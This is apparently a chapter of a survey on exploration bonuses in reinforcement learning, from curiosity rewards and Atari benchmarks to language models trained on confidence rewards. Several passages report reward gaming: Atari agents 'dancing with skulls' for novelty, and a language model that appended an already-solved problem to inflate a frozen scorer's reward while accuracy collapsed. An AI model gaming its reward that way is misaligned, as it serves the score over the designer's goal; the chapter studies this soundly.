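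*Beyond Surprise* (Le, Do and colleagues, 2024) tested disagreement in a maze where the agent carries the television with it. The agent can look at a fresh image of white noise at any moment instead of searching for a red box, which gives a reward of 1. The paper also tested random network distillation, in which the agent learns to predict the output of a fixed random network for the image it sees. The same image always produces the same output, so a familiar image gives little reward, but a television with unlimited channels can always show a new one.

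Neither method did better than an agent with no bonus, which scored about 0.85, probably because an agent in Le and colleagues' maze can often find the box unaided. In Burda and colleagues' maze, by contrast, the agent without a bonus never found the goal.

Le and colleagues' own method scored about 0.9. It keeps a memory of past prediction errors and rewards the agent only for errors that the memory cannot reproduce. White noise produces large errors, but the researchers expect the memory to learn to reproduce them, which would end the reward. The agent therefore needs a memory that easily reproduces errors caused by noise but still reproduces new errors poorly.

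### Estimating the noise

Mavor-Parker and colleagues have the model estimate the noise so that they can subtract it from the reward. For each situation, the model gives a prediction $\hat{o}$ and an estimate $\hat{\sigma}^2$ of how large its squared error will be. It learns both by minimising

$$\frac{(o-\hat{o})^2}{2\hat{\sigma}^2} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\log\hat{\sigma}^2$$

A larger $\hat{\sigma}^2$ makes the first term smaller and the second larger. With $\lambda = 1$, the two balance when $\hat{\sigma}^2$ equals the average squared error. The agent's reward is

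$$r = (o-\hat{o})^2 - \eta\,\hat{\sigma}^2$$

where $\eta$ sets how much of the estimate to subtract. With $\eta = 1$, the television in the earlier example pays 1 − 1, or zero, once the model has learned how noisy it is.

The estimate $\hat{\sigma}^2$ moves towards the average squared error, whatever causes that error. In the unfamiliar room, where the error is 8, the best-fitting estimate is also 8, which would cancel the reward for a room the agent could learn about. The method therefore relies on the estimate lagging behind the error in new places. An agent that learned to estimate its errors much faster than it learned to correct them would lose its reward for exploring. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee the method will cleanly separate noise from learnable error, and that the estimates may be unreliable in situations very different from anything the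 agent has seen.

The method worked well despite noise in experiments. In grid worlds with four or six rooms, one action filled about half of the agent's view with random values. This noise made agents rewarded for plain prediction error visit far fewer places, while agents that subtracted the noise were almost unaffected. In Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders, an extra action replaced the screen with random photographs. The method outperformed plain prediction error, inverse-dynamics features and random network distillation when this action was available, although the last two outperformed the method without the photographs.

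The researchers set $\eta$ to 2 in those two games. An accurate estimate of the noise then gives the television a reward of −1 instead of zero, so the agent has a reason to avoid it. This penalty may explain part of the success, but a designer would not always want it, since the route to a goal may pass through something unpredictable.

In Bank Heist, subtracting the noise made the car cover more of the maze but score less, because the trap it escaped had been earning it points.

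Hou and colleagues compared these remedies in a version of Mountain Car, the task with the underpowered car in a valley. They divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 cells and counted how many the agent visited. In the noisy version, the agent could freeze the car and receive random readings instead. The figures are averages over five runs.

| Reward | Cells visited without noise | Cells visited with noise | Loss |
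|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12% |
| Disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% | 39% |
| Error minus estimated noise | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60% |
| Error with inverse-dynamics features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 86% |

Adding noise took plain prediction error with inverse-dynamics features from nearly the best choice to the worst. Learning progress lost the least, but it scored lower than disagreement without noise, and its lead with noise is small given that its results varied by about 15 points between runs. The poor result for estimated noise is hard to reconcile with Mavor-Parker and colleagues' own findings. They chose their method's two settings, $\lambda$ and $\eta$, separately for different worlds, and other settings might have done better.

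### Conditional information gain

A planner with a disagreement reward can waste time even without a noisy TV. If its models disagree about one junction in a maze, a plan that keeps returning there earns the full reward for each visit, although one visit might resolve the disagreement. Joseph and colleagues designed a reward that accounts for this by estimating how much each step of a plan would teach the agent beyond what it would have learned from the earlier steps. This reward is a form of information gain.

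The agent has five models. At each imagined step it calculates $K_{tt}$, the amount by which they disagree, and a list $\mathbf{k}_t$ of how closely the pattern of disagreement matches the pattern at each earlier step. If $K_{<t}$ holds the same quantities for the earlier steps alone, and $N$ is an estimate of the noise, the reward is

$$r_t = \log\left(K_{tt} + N - \mathbf{k}_t^{\top}\left(K_{<t} + N I\right)^{-1}\mathbf{k}_t\right)$$

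Suppose the disagreement is 4 at each of two steps and the noise is 1. The reward for the first step is log 5, or 1.61. If the second step concerns something unrelated, its reward is also 1.61. If it repeats the first, the subtracted term is 4²/5, or 3.2, and the reward is log 1.8, or 0.59. The reward for a step on which the models fully agree is log 1, or zero.

Joseph and colleagues tested this reward on twelve tasks, five of them with noise that the agent could trigger. The agents never received a reward for solving the task. In three grid worlds, the researchers counted how often the agents solved it while exploring. In the noisy versions, the action for dropping an object randomly changed the colours of the floor or of an orb. Only agents using conditional information gain or plain disagreement still solved the task a meaningful number of times, and those using conditional information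 gain solved it more often in all three worlds. With five other methods, including random network distillation and prediction error with inverse-dynamics features, the number of successes fell to nearly zero.

One of those five bonuses rewards the agent for reaching states unlike the others it has visited. In one grid world without noise, it had about twice as many successes as conditional information gain. Results in Mountain Car were similar. A designer who chooses a bonus by its results without noise may therefore choose one that is useless when noise is present.

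The other tasks involved simulated robots. In a maze whose walls changed colour when a four-legged robot moved in a certain way, conditional information gain kept nearly all its coverage, while plain disagreement lost some. In a puzzle with nine buttons, disagreement combined with a bonus for novelty within the episode did better with noise than without, and beat conditional information gain. The researchers have no clear explanation for this. On a task picked at random from all twelve, conditional information gain had at least a 79% chance of beating any given rival, based on five runs per task.

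Rewards based on disagreement between models are immune to noise only once the models have seen enough of it to agree about it. An agent that gains new ways of producing noise therefore has to learn about each one. Joseph and colleagues argue that these rewards are immune by construction, because disagreement vanishes where the outcome is random. That claim seems too strong, since plain disagreement performed worse with noise in both their own robot maze and Hou and colleagues' Mountain Car experiments.

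The new reward has the same requirements as plain disagreement, and it also needs a model good enough to imagine useful sequences of steps. It uses a single estimate of the noise for the whole world, although some places may be much noisier than others. It also takes more computation as lookahead grows, because one part of the calculation grows with the cube of the number of steps. The computation for that part is negligible at 15 steps but would be about 300 times as large at 100. Joseph and colleagues also expect the errors of a small set of models to build up over such long sequences.

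## Exploration bonuses in Atari games

Games for the Atari 2600, an early home console, are a standard test for learning programs. One of them, Montezuma's Revenge, became the main demonstration of exploration bonuses. The player moves through a building of many rooms, collecting keys and avoiding hazards. Bonuses greatly raised scores in this game but were much less effective across the rest of the collection. In this section, capability means how long the agent learns and how strong its learning algorithm is, and in one experiment, how far ahead it looks.

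### Why Montezuma's Revenge was hard

Rewards in Montezuma's Revenge can be hundreds of actions apart, and many wrong actions along the way are fatal. An untrained agent acts more or less at random. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) estimate that random play reaches the key in the first room once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the room once every few million. An agent learns slowly from such rare successes, as it does from the fish in Sorg's grid.

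*Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) reports that agents without a bonus scored at most 2,500 points, even with up to 22 billion frames (screen images) of experience. Pitfall, another Atari game, is even harder. It has only 32 rewards spread over 255 rooms, and many actions lose a few points, so agents learn to stand still or pace near the start.

### Random network distillation

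Burda and colleagues' method measures how unfamiliar a screen is by how badly one neural network copies another:

1. Both networks turn the current screen $o$ into a list of numbers. The target network $f$ has random weights that never change. The predictor network $\hat{f}$ learns.
2. The bonus is the squared distance between the two lists, $r = \lVert \hat{f}(o) - f(o) \rVert^2$.
3. The predictor trains on the screens that the agent has seen, which reduces the distance for those screens and for similar ones.
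4. The program rescales the bonus, as in Burda and colleagues' earlier study of curiosity.
5. The agent estimates its future task reward and its future bonus separately, and adds the two estimates when it judges a situation.

The fixed target removes only part of the noisy-TV problem. The separate estimates allow the bonus to continue past the end of a game. If it stopped there, the agent might avoid a risky jump into a new room. Task rewards do stop at "game over", because otherwise the agent could repeatedly collect an early reward, die and start again.

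The table gives the average scores after about two billion frames, with a human average for comparison.

| Game | No bonus | With the bonus | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

To the researchers' knowledge, this was the first program to beat the human average on Montezuma's Revenge without human demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. Later programs have far surpassed its score. Even with no task reward, this first program consistently found more than half of the first level's 24 rooms.

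### Dancing with skulls

Burda and colleagues noticed that once a trained agent had collected all the rewards it could reliably get, it often kept playing with dangerous objects. In Montezuma's Revenge, it jumped back and forth over a moving skull, slipped between laser gates and stepped on and off vanishing bridges. The researchers called this "dancing with skulls". They suggest that these dangerous states stay novel because they are hard to reach, so the agent has seen them less often than safe ones.

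A beginner could not behave like this, because it would die on the first or second jump. Like the bicycle that rode in circles, the agent needs some skill before it can collect this part of the bonus. The harm to the designer's goal is less clear. Burda and colleagues didn't measure how many points the dancing lost, and an agent that has found no further rewards gives up little by dancing and may even discover something. The dancing would do harm if the agent stayed with the skull when it could have found a way into a new room.

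Another of their experiments comes closer to a direct test. They began with a discount factor of 0.99 for both kinds of reward, which gives an effective horizon of about 100 steps. Raising it to 0.999 for the task rewards, a horizon of about 1,000 steps, greatly improved the score. When they raised it for the bonus too, the score fell. In agents that had no task reward, the same change had, if anything, increased the number of rooms they found. So a longer horizon for the bonus seems to have made the agents worse at the game without making them worse at pursuing the bonus. But this comparison rests on five runs per setting, and a repeat of the best setting with ten runs gave very different scores.

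More experience, however, helped one version of the agent. It averaged 7,570 points with 32 copies of the game running in parallel, and 10,070 with 1,024 copies and about ten times as many frames in total. The researchers made the bonus fade at the same rate per update in both cases, so the gain came from the agent and not from a longer-lasting bonus.

### A bonus that runs out

The opposite problem is a bonus that disappears too soon. Ecoffet and colleagues describe most exploration bonuses as a resource that the agent consumes. In their example, an agent starts each game between two mazes. It explores half of the west maze, then wanders by chance into the east maze and explores all of it. Half of the west maze is still new, but the route there is familiar and earns no bonus, and the agent may have forgotten it while learning the east maze. Ecoffet and colleagues call this failure to return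 to a promising area detachment. Restoring the bonus slowly would give the agent another chance, but the agent might repeat the same process.

A second problem, called derailment, arises because agents usually mix some random actions into their play, which can spoil a long route that requires precise actions. If one action in a hundred is random and any random action is fatal, an agent completes a route of 300 actions only about 5% of the time.

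*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) describes a remedy called Go-Explore, which keeps an archive of the situations it has reached and how it reached them. It picks one, returns to it without exploring on the way, and explores from there. In most of the experiments it returns by resetting the simulator to a saved state. A second phase then trains a network to play well even when the game is unpredictable. Go-Explore averaged 43,791 points on Montezuma's Revenge. With some hand-coded knowledge of the game, such as the player's position and room, it averaged 1,731,645, above the human record of 1.2 million.

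The same paper directly compares an archive with a bonus. A simulated robot arm had to put an object on a particular shelf and got a reward only for success. Go-Explore solved the task. Another agent got a bonus for reaching rarely visited situations, which were defined in the same way as those in the archive. It found no reward in a billion frames, 50 times as many as Go-Explore used to explore.

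In detachment, the agent abandons the frontier because its memory is poor. A better memory should reduce the problem, so detachment does not fit the claim that a bonus becomes harmful as the agent improves. But it complicates the most obvious fix for an outdated bonus, which is to let it fade.

### Sixty games instead of one

Researchers usually tuned exploration bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge. Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, tested several of these bonuses on 60 Atari games with the same learning algorithm, Rainbow, which combines several improvements to deep Q-learning. They compared the bonuses with an agent that had none and took random actions, more often at first and then one time in a hundred.

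On Montezuma's Revenge, the random explorer scored 780 and the agent with an exploration bonus, random network distillation, scored 5,199. In Chopper Command, where rewards are easy to find, the random explorer scored 12,578 and the agent with the bonus scored 2,675. After 200 million frames, the agent with the bonus scored higher in 25 games and lower in 34, with one tie. Many of these differences are tiny. Counting only differences larger than 10%, and leaving out two games with scores near zero, the agent with the bonus scored higher in 6 games and lower in 14.

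An exploration bonus that works in one game but not another has failed to transfer between games, which isn't evidence about how it performs at different capability levels. Tuning on the wrong game does not fully explain the failure, since Taïga and colleagues retuned two of the bonuses on five other games and saw no improvement on easy games outside those five.

Their published scores also cover earlier stages of training, so it is possible to hold the game, the bonus and the algorithm fixed and look only at learning time:

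| Frames of training | Games with the bonus ahead | Games with the bonus behind |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 35 | 25 |
| 50 million | 33 | 26 |
| 100 million | 24 | 36 |
| 200 million | 25 | 34 |

In Seaquest, for instance, the agent with the bonus was slightly ahead at 50 million frames, with 5,037 points to 4,916, but well behind at 200 million, with 11,821 to 16,045. The general claim predicts this pattern, but the evidence is fairly weak. From the first row to the last, 20 games moved against the bonus and 10 moved in its favour, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten. A late deficit may also come from bad habits the agent picked up early. In Chopper Command, the bonus did harm from the start.

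The strength of the learning algorithm matters as well. Researchers had classified seven games as hard to explore because DQN, an older algorithm, did badly on them with random exploration. With Rainbow, random exploration did about as well as the bonuses on most of the other six, and clearly better in Gravitar. Taïga and colleagues suggest that Rainbow makes the bonus redundant because it stores past experience and replays the most instructive parts more often, so it learns more from a rare reward. They conclude that the benefits seen in weaker learners did not carry over to stronger ones, though they relied on other people's results for the weaker learners. If they are right, this resembles the worm world, where a bird with enough lookahead no longer needed its bonus.

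In the game James Bond, the effect of the bonus also seems to depend on the algorithm. Random network distillation raised Rainbow's score from 722 to 840. But *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) found that with PPO, the algorithm Burda and colleagues used, the agent did much better without the bonus.

### Bonuses that fade

The simplest bonuses that fade depend on the visit count $n(s,a)$, like the novelty reward $1/(n(s,a)+1)$. A common version declines more slowly:

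$$r_{\text{count}} = \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{n(s,a)}}$$

The exploration bonus $\beta/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of visits, falls to a tenth of its initial size after 100 visits and to a hundredth after 10,000. Alexander Strehl and Michael Littman proved in 2008 that if $\beta$ is large enough, an agent with this bonus will very probably act almost optimally by the designer's objective on all but a number of steps that grows at most polynomially with the size of the world.

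The proof assumes that the world has finitely many states, that the agent builds a model of it from its counts, and that at every step the agent follows the best plan in that model, taking into account all future rewards and bonuses. A short-sighted planner may never head for an unexplored area because the bonus there lies beyond its lookahead. The $\beta$ in the proof is proportional to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so an agent with a horizon ten times as long needs a bonus at least ten times as large for the guarantee. The bonus must grow with the horizon because a mistake in the model can affect more of the rewards the agent considers.

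In Atari games, the agent rarely sees exactly the same screen twice, so nearly every count would be zero or one. Pseudo-counts get round this by using a model that estimates how common each screen is. If the model's estimate for a screen is $\rho$ before it trains on that screen once more and $\rho'$ afterwards, the pseudo-count is

$$\hat{N} = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho' - \rho}$$

A screen whose estimated share rises from 1% to 1.09% has a pseudo-count of 11. In Taïga and colleagues' tests, an agent with a bonus based on pseudo-counts scored 5,028 on Montezuma's Revenge, nearly as much as one using random network distillation. Across the 60 games, it did better than random exploration in 18 and worse in 41. So a bonus that fades as screens become familiar can still hurt performance within the time these agents had.

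A designer can also shrink the bonus on a schedule. Chen and colleagues found that steadily reducing it during training gave better results across Atari games than keeping its weight fixed. But *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a run on Montezuma's Revenge in which the bonus fell to zero by the halfway point. The score dropped sharply as the bonus ran out and never recovered. The agent evidently still needed the bonus, and a schedule fixed in advance can't be adjusted to when a particular agent stops needing it.

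### Letting the score set the bonus

Agent57, a program from the AI company DeepMind, uses the game score to set the strength of its bonus. Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020, *Agent57*) built it from their earlier program, Never Give Up, whose bonus has two parts. One rewards situations that are new within the current game and resets with each new game. The other, based on random network distillation, fades over the whole of training. Earlier bonuses gave an agent no reason to return to a place once it was no longer new, even if the agent might still learn something there. *Never Give Up* identifies this weakness, and the first part of its bonus partly addresses it.

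Agent57 trains 32 policies at once, each with its own bonus strength and discount factor. Policies with a strong bonus have short horizons, and policies with little or no bonus have long ones. Before each game, a controller chooses a policy based on the policies' recent scores, with some random choices mixed in. It uses only recent scores because the best choice changes as the agent learns. Badia and colleagues expected policies with strong bonuses to do better early on and the others to do better later.

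Agent57 was the first learning program to beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in a widely used set. The best earlier programs had beaten it on 51 and 52. The controller explains only part of this improvement, because Badia and colleagues also separated the estimates for task reward and bonus and changed how the network learns from long sequences. Ecoffet and colleagues note that the tests used easier, mostly deterministic versions of the games.

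The controller can compare policies only if some of them score. In games like Montezuma's Revenge, almost none do at first, so the controller has little basis for comparison until one happens to find a reward.

Chen and colleagues' method, EIPO (extrinsic-intrinsic policy optimization), sets the strength of the bonus through a constraint. The agent should earn as much total reward as it can, provided that it loses nothing by the designer's objective. In the notation used earlier for a task reward $R_O$ and a bonus $B$, the problem is

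$$\max_{\pi}\; V_{R_O+B}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_{R_O}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} V_{R_O}(\pi')$$

The best possible task return on the right is unknown, so EIPO trains a second policy, $\pi_O$, on the task reward alone and uses its return instead. The first policy pursues $(1+\alpha)R_O + B$, and the method adjusts $\alpha$ by comparing the two:

$$\alpha \leftarrow \alpha - \eta\left[V_{R_O}(\pi) - V_{R_O}(\pi_O)\right]$$

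If the policy with the bonus earns 80 in task reward, the policy without it earns 100, and $\eta$ is 0.01, then $\alpha$ rises by 0.2, which reduces the weight on the bonus. When the policy with the bonus earns more, $\alpha$ falls and the weight increases.

Chen and colleagues tested this on 61 Atari games, using random network distillation as the bonus. On a game picked at random, a run with the ordinary bonus had a 49% chance of beating a run without one, so the bonus gave no overall advantage. With EIPO the chance was 65%. EIPO also had a 59% chance of beating the bonus that shrank on a schedule. On the games where the ordinary bonus helped, EIPO did about as well as the better of two ordinary versions, so its improvement elsewhere did not come with worse results on hard games.

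In most games, $\alpha$ rose during training, so the agent did best with a weaker bonus as it improved. In some it fell, and in Carnival the score jumped near the end of training as the bonus gained weight. A designer therefore cannot assume that a stronger agent always needs a smaller bonus. The gains were less consistent when Chen and colleagues replaced the bonus with one for prediction error. EIPO's comparison also depends on how good its second policy is. If neither policy has found any reward, comparing them cannot show how much reward the agent loses because of the bonus.

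### Correcting the bonus action by action

A potential-based bonus leaves the best policy unchanged, but Forbes and colleagues found that existing ways of converting random network distillation into such a bonus failed on Montezuma's Revenge. One version subtracts the accumulated bonus at the last step of the game. With a discount factor of 0.99 and games of up to 4,500 steps, the final penalty must be up to about $10^{19}$ times the early bonuses to cancel them. Agents trained this way soon learned to stand still and never scored. Subtracting each bonus one step after the agent receives it worked better, but not as well as the ordinary bonus.

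Their own method changes the bonus only where it would reverse the agent's preference between actions. It uses the agent's separate estimates of task reward and bonus. Let $V_O$ and $V_B$ be what the agent expects of each from the current state, and $Q_O$ the task reward that it expects after the action in question. $V_B'$ is the bonus that it expects from the next state, and $F$ is the bonus for the action itself. The method first computes

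$$\Omega = V_O - Q_O + V_B - \gamma V_B' - F$$

and then adds a correction to the bonus:

$$F_2 = \begin{cases} \min(0,\; \Omega - \varepsilon) & \text{if } Q_O < V_O \\ \max(0,\; \Omega) & \text{if } Q_O \ge V_O \end{cases}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny positive number. Suppose that the agent expects 10 in task reward and 2 in bonus. Jumping over a skull would lower the task reward to 9, pay a bonus of 3 at once and leave a discounted 1.9 to come. The jump's total is 13.9, against 12 for carrying on as usual, so the agent would jump. Here $\Omega$ is −1.9, and the correction brings the jump's total to just under 12. If the jump had paid a bonus of only 0.5, its total would have been 11.4, and the method would have left the bonus alone.

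When the agent knows of no task rewards, all actions score equally on the designer's objective, so the method leaves unusually large bonuses in place and novelty can still guide the agent. For the same reason, the method would not stop an agent from dancing with skulls after it has collected every reward it knows about, unless the dancing put some expected reward at risk.

Forbes and colleagues prove that the corrected bonus preserves the best policies, assuming the estimates are exact and training ends only at policies that meet a stability condition. The estimates are poor early in training, so one version phases the correction in. Over 20 runs on Montezuma's Revenge, that version scored higher than the ordinary bonus, with a p-value of 0.038. It was the best of three versions, so the evidence for an improvement is modest. Forbes and colleagues did not test the method on the games where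 bonuses usually do harm.

### The position in 2026

*Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) describes a successor to Agent57 that reached the human benchmark on all 57 games with about a 200th of the experience Agent57 needed. Finding a bonus that a designer can set once and leave alone is still an open problem. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) treated detachment as unsolved for ordinary novelty bonuses. In 2026, Joseph and colleagues used grid worlds to show that random network distillation is still vulnerable to noise. Agent57 and EIPO adapt the bonus to the agent, but both need a task score to do it.

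*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu et al., 2025) studies an agent that explores without a bonus. The agent receives a single goal state and no rewards. It learns a description of each state and heads for states whose descriptions resemble the goal's. As it searches an area without success, the descriptions there become less like the goal's, so it moves on. Once it reaches the goal, the descriptions along the successful route become more like the goal's, and it follows that route again. It therefore switches from exploring to exploiting without a schedule or a bonus weight. The experiments used mazes and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where a designer can easily specify the finished state. In most Atari games the aim is a high score, so there is no such state to give the agent.

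## Language models rewarded for their own confidence

In the Atari games, an intrinsic reward supplemented the score. Some recent methods for training language models use only an intrinsic reward. This reward is almost the opposite of a curiosity reward, because the model earns it by being confident in what it writes or by giving the same answer every time. The designer still wants correct answers. Accuracy usually rises with the reward at first, but in many experiments it later falls while the reward keeps rising.

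In this section, capability means training time, measured in steps, and the model's prior knowledge of the subject, which comes closest to model accuracy. A few comparisons vary model size instead. All the language models in these experiments are small, with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

### Training without an answer key

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and samples one. These probabilities are its policy.

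The usual way to improve a model at mathematics requires an answer key. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and a program gives a reward of 1 to those whose final answer matches the key and 0 to the rest. A common training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), converts the rewards for one problem into

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

and makes solution $i$ more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Answer keys are expensive, and for problems that no expert can solve they may not exist.

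To train without a key, a designer can keep this procedure and change only the reward. Let $\pi_t(v)$ be the probability that the model gives to token $v$ at position $t$ of a solution with $T$ tokens, and let $|V|$ be the size of the vocabulary. The token-entropy reward is

$$r_{\text{entropy}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H_t, \qquad H_t = -\sum_v \pi_t(v)\log \pi_t(v)$$

Self-certainty measures how far the model's probabilities are from a uniform distribution $U$, which gives every token the same chance:

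$$r_{\text{certainty}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\text{KL}}(U \,\|\, \pi_t) = -\frac{1}{T\,|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_v \log\big(|V|\,\pi_t(v)\big)$$

The majority-vote reward compares final answers only:

$$r_{\text{vote}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the solution's answer is the most common one in its group} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

None of these rewards depends on whether the answer is right. With a vocabulary of just two tokens, the confidence rewards for a single position are as follows:

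| Probabilities | Token-entropy reward | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | −0.33 | 0.51 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | −0.06 | 1.61 |
| 0.999 and 0.001 | −0.01 | 2.76 |

The entropy reward cannot rise above zero, but self-certainty has no upper limit.

All three rewards reduce policy entropy. The token-entropy reward does so by definition, because its average is the negative of the policy entropy. For self-certainty, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *No Free Lunch* that a gradient step changes the score that determines each token's probability in proportion to $\pi_t(v) - 1/|V|$, which shifts probability towards tokens that are already likelier than average. With two tokens at probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the scores change by +0.4 and −0.4 times the step size. The proof assumes that each score can be adjusted separately and that the gradient of self-certainty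 is applied directly, whereas GRPO uses self-certainty only to rank whole solutions. In the experiments, entropy also fell steadily with GRPO.

A majority-vote reward moves probability from rare answers to the most common one. This reduces the variety of final answers, but the model can still reach the same answer in different ways. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found that policy entropy as a whole also fell, and faster than in training with an answer key.

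### Early gains

In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained models on 7,500 mathematics problems with self-certainty as the only reward. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters. GSM8K is a set of primary-school word problems, and MATH500 contains 500 harder problems.

| Test and reward | Before training | After 10 steps | At the end |
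|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, answer key | 67.3% | 75.8% | 82.6% |
| GSM8K, self-certainty | 67.3% | 81.1% | 79.2% |
| MATH500, answer key | 54.4% | 59.6% | 63.6% |
| MATH500, self-certainty | 54.4% | 61.8% | 61.2% |

The model rewarded for self-certainty improved faster at first, but the model rewarded using an answer key had better final results. On a test of writing code, which neither model had been trained on, the self-certainty model scored 15.3% and the answer-key model 8.5%. Training with a random reward badly damaged the model, so confidence evidently carries some information about quality.

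Zhao and colleagues also trained the model with self-certainty for one pass through the problems, then with the answer key for a second. It scored 67.2% on MATH500, compared with 64.4% after two passes with the key. A designer who has a key may therefore still want to use the confidence reward early in training.

In the main runs, the model being trained scored its own confidence, so the reward changed as the model did. When a frozen copy of the original model did the scoring, the trained model learned around step 100 to add a second, already solved problem to its answer, which raised its score while accuracy collapsed. The general claim describes this situation, in which the reward stays fixed while the agent gets better at earning it.

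Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that updating the scorer prevents such exploitation seems to have been true only for the length of their runs. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used the same method, with an updated scorer, on Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. In both models, self-certainty rose while accuracy on held-out problems fell to zero.

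### Better format, then worse reasoning

Zhang and colleagues trained several models with three confidence rewards. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 steps and then declined. With self-certainty as the reward, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 52.4% to 58.3% at step 20, then fell to 45.4% at step 80.

The model has to put its final answer in a marked box, and a right answer outside the box counts as wrong. Zhang and colleagues therefore sorted 496 of its answers (495 at step 20) by correctness and by format:

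| Training step | Right and correctly formatted | Right but badly formatted | All right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

(The paper swaps the two totals, giving the last as 235, which is the number of wrong answers.) Up to step 20, the model solved no more problems than before but formatted nearly all its solutions correctly. After that, it began to get more problems wrong.

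One example, from Qwen3-1.7B trained with the token-entropy reward, shows both stages. The problem is to find the remainder when a long polynomial is divided by $x^2 - 1$. Before training, the model found the right remainder, $-13x + 3$, after about 2,800 tokens, but kept rechecking it until it reached the length limit. After 40 training steps, it gave a short, correct solution. After 80, it miscalculated 5 + 7 − 12 − 8 − 5 as −5 instead of −13 and finished without checking.

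Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to the loss of words such as "but", "wait" and "maybe", where a model often changes course. The next word is hard to predict at these points, so a reward for confidence discourages such words. In Qwen3-1.7B, their frequency fell from 0.054 to 0.034 over 80 steps. The explanation fits Qwen3-4B less well, because the frequency was 0.044 at both step 20 and step 80, while accuracy on MATH500 fell from 57.1% to 52.2%.

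### Blending two models

A base model has only learned to predict text. An instruction-tuned model has had further training in following requests, and its policy entropy is usually lower. Zhang and colleagues made intermediate models by averaging the two sets of weights,

$$\theta = r\,\theta_{\text{instruct}} + (1-r)\,\theta_{\text{base}}$$

and then trained each one with self-certainty.

| Share of instruction-tuned weights ($r$) | Starting entropy | Effect of training |
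|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.812 | clear gain |
| 0.05 | 0.828 | clear gain |
| 0.10 | 0.709 | clear gain |
| 0.15 | 0.489 | clear gain |
| 0.20 | 0.436 | little or no gain |
| 1 | 0.377 | little or no gain |

They conclude that the reward works only if the model starts with high entropy. But a model with more instruction-tuned weights in the blend is probably also better at putting its answer in the box, which would leave it less to gain from the reward. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

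Under either explanation, the reward resembles the recency bonus in the worm world, which compensated for a particular weakness and was useless once that weakness was gone. The confidence reward can also do harm. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct had no early gain on MATH500, and its score fell from 63.6% to 49.6% in 80 steps.

The reward can still work for a more capable model. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had trained on a large amount of mathematics, and with self-certainty as the reward, its accuracy on MATH500 rose from 53.2% to 67.0% over 80 steps and was still rising at the end. With token entropy, it reached 70.0% at step 60 and then slipped to 67.2%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model with strong knowledge can reason well with fewer changes of direction. Part of the long rise may again come from better formatting, because before this training the model solved only 26.5% of the primary-school problems,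 about half its rate on the harder MATH500 problems.

### What sharpening predicts

He and colleagues argue that all these rewards do the same thing, which they call sharpening: they make the model surer of the answers it already prefers. Their main theorem concerns the majority vote on a single problem. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives its most common answer. Training may include a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for moving away from an earlier version of the model. Under that penalty, the best response to the reward changes $p$ to $p'$, where

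$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With $\beta = 1$, a probability of 0.4 would rise to 0.64, then 0.83, then 0.93. An actual training step goes only part of the way. He and colleagues prove that if the most common answer stays the same and each step makes it likelier, the model ends up giving that answer every time. (These conditions are slightly too weak, since a probability can keep rising and still level off below 1. The conclusion holds if each step covers at least a fixed fraction of the possible distance.)

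Sharpening can raise accuracy a good deal without teaching the model anything. Suppose that on 60 of 100 problems the model's most common answer is right and has a probability of 0.5, while on the other 40 a less common answer is right and has a probability of 0.2. Average accuracy is then 38%. After complete sharpening, the model always gives its most common answer, so accuracy rises to 60%.

Accuracy can end up well above or far below the level of the original majority vote, although on this account it should rise to that level and stay there. He et al. trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by majority vote on the 30 problems of a mathematics competition. Its individual answers were then right 68.1% of the time, whereas a vote among 1,024 of its answers before training was right 50.8% of the time. With thousands of training problems, however, accuracy collapses.

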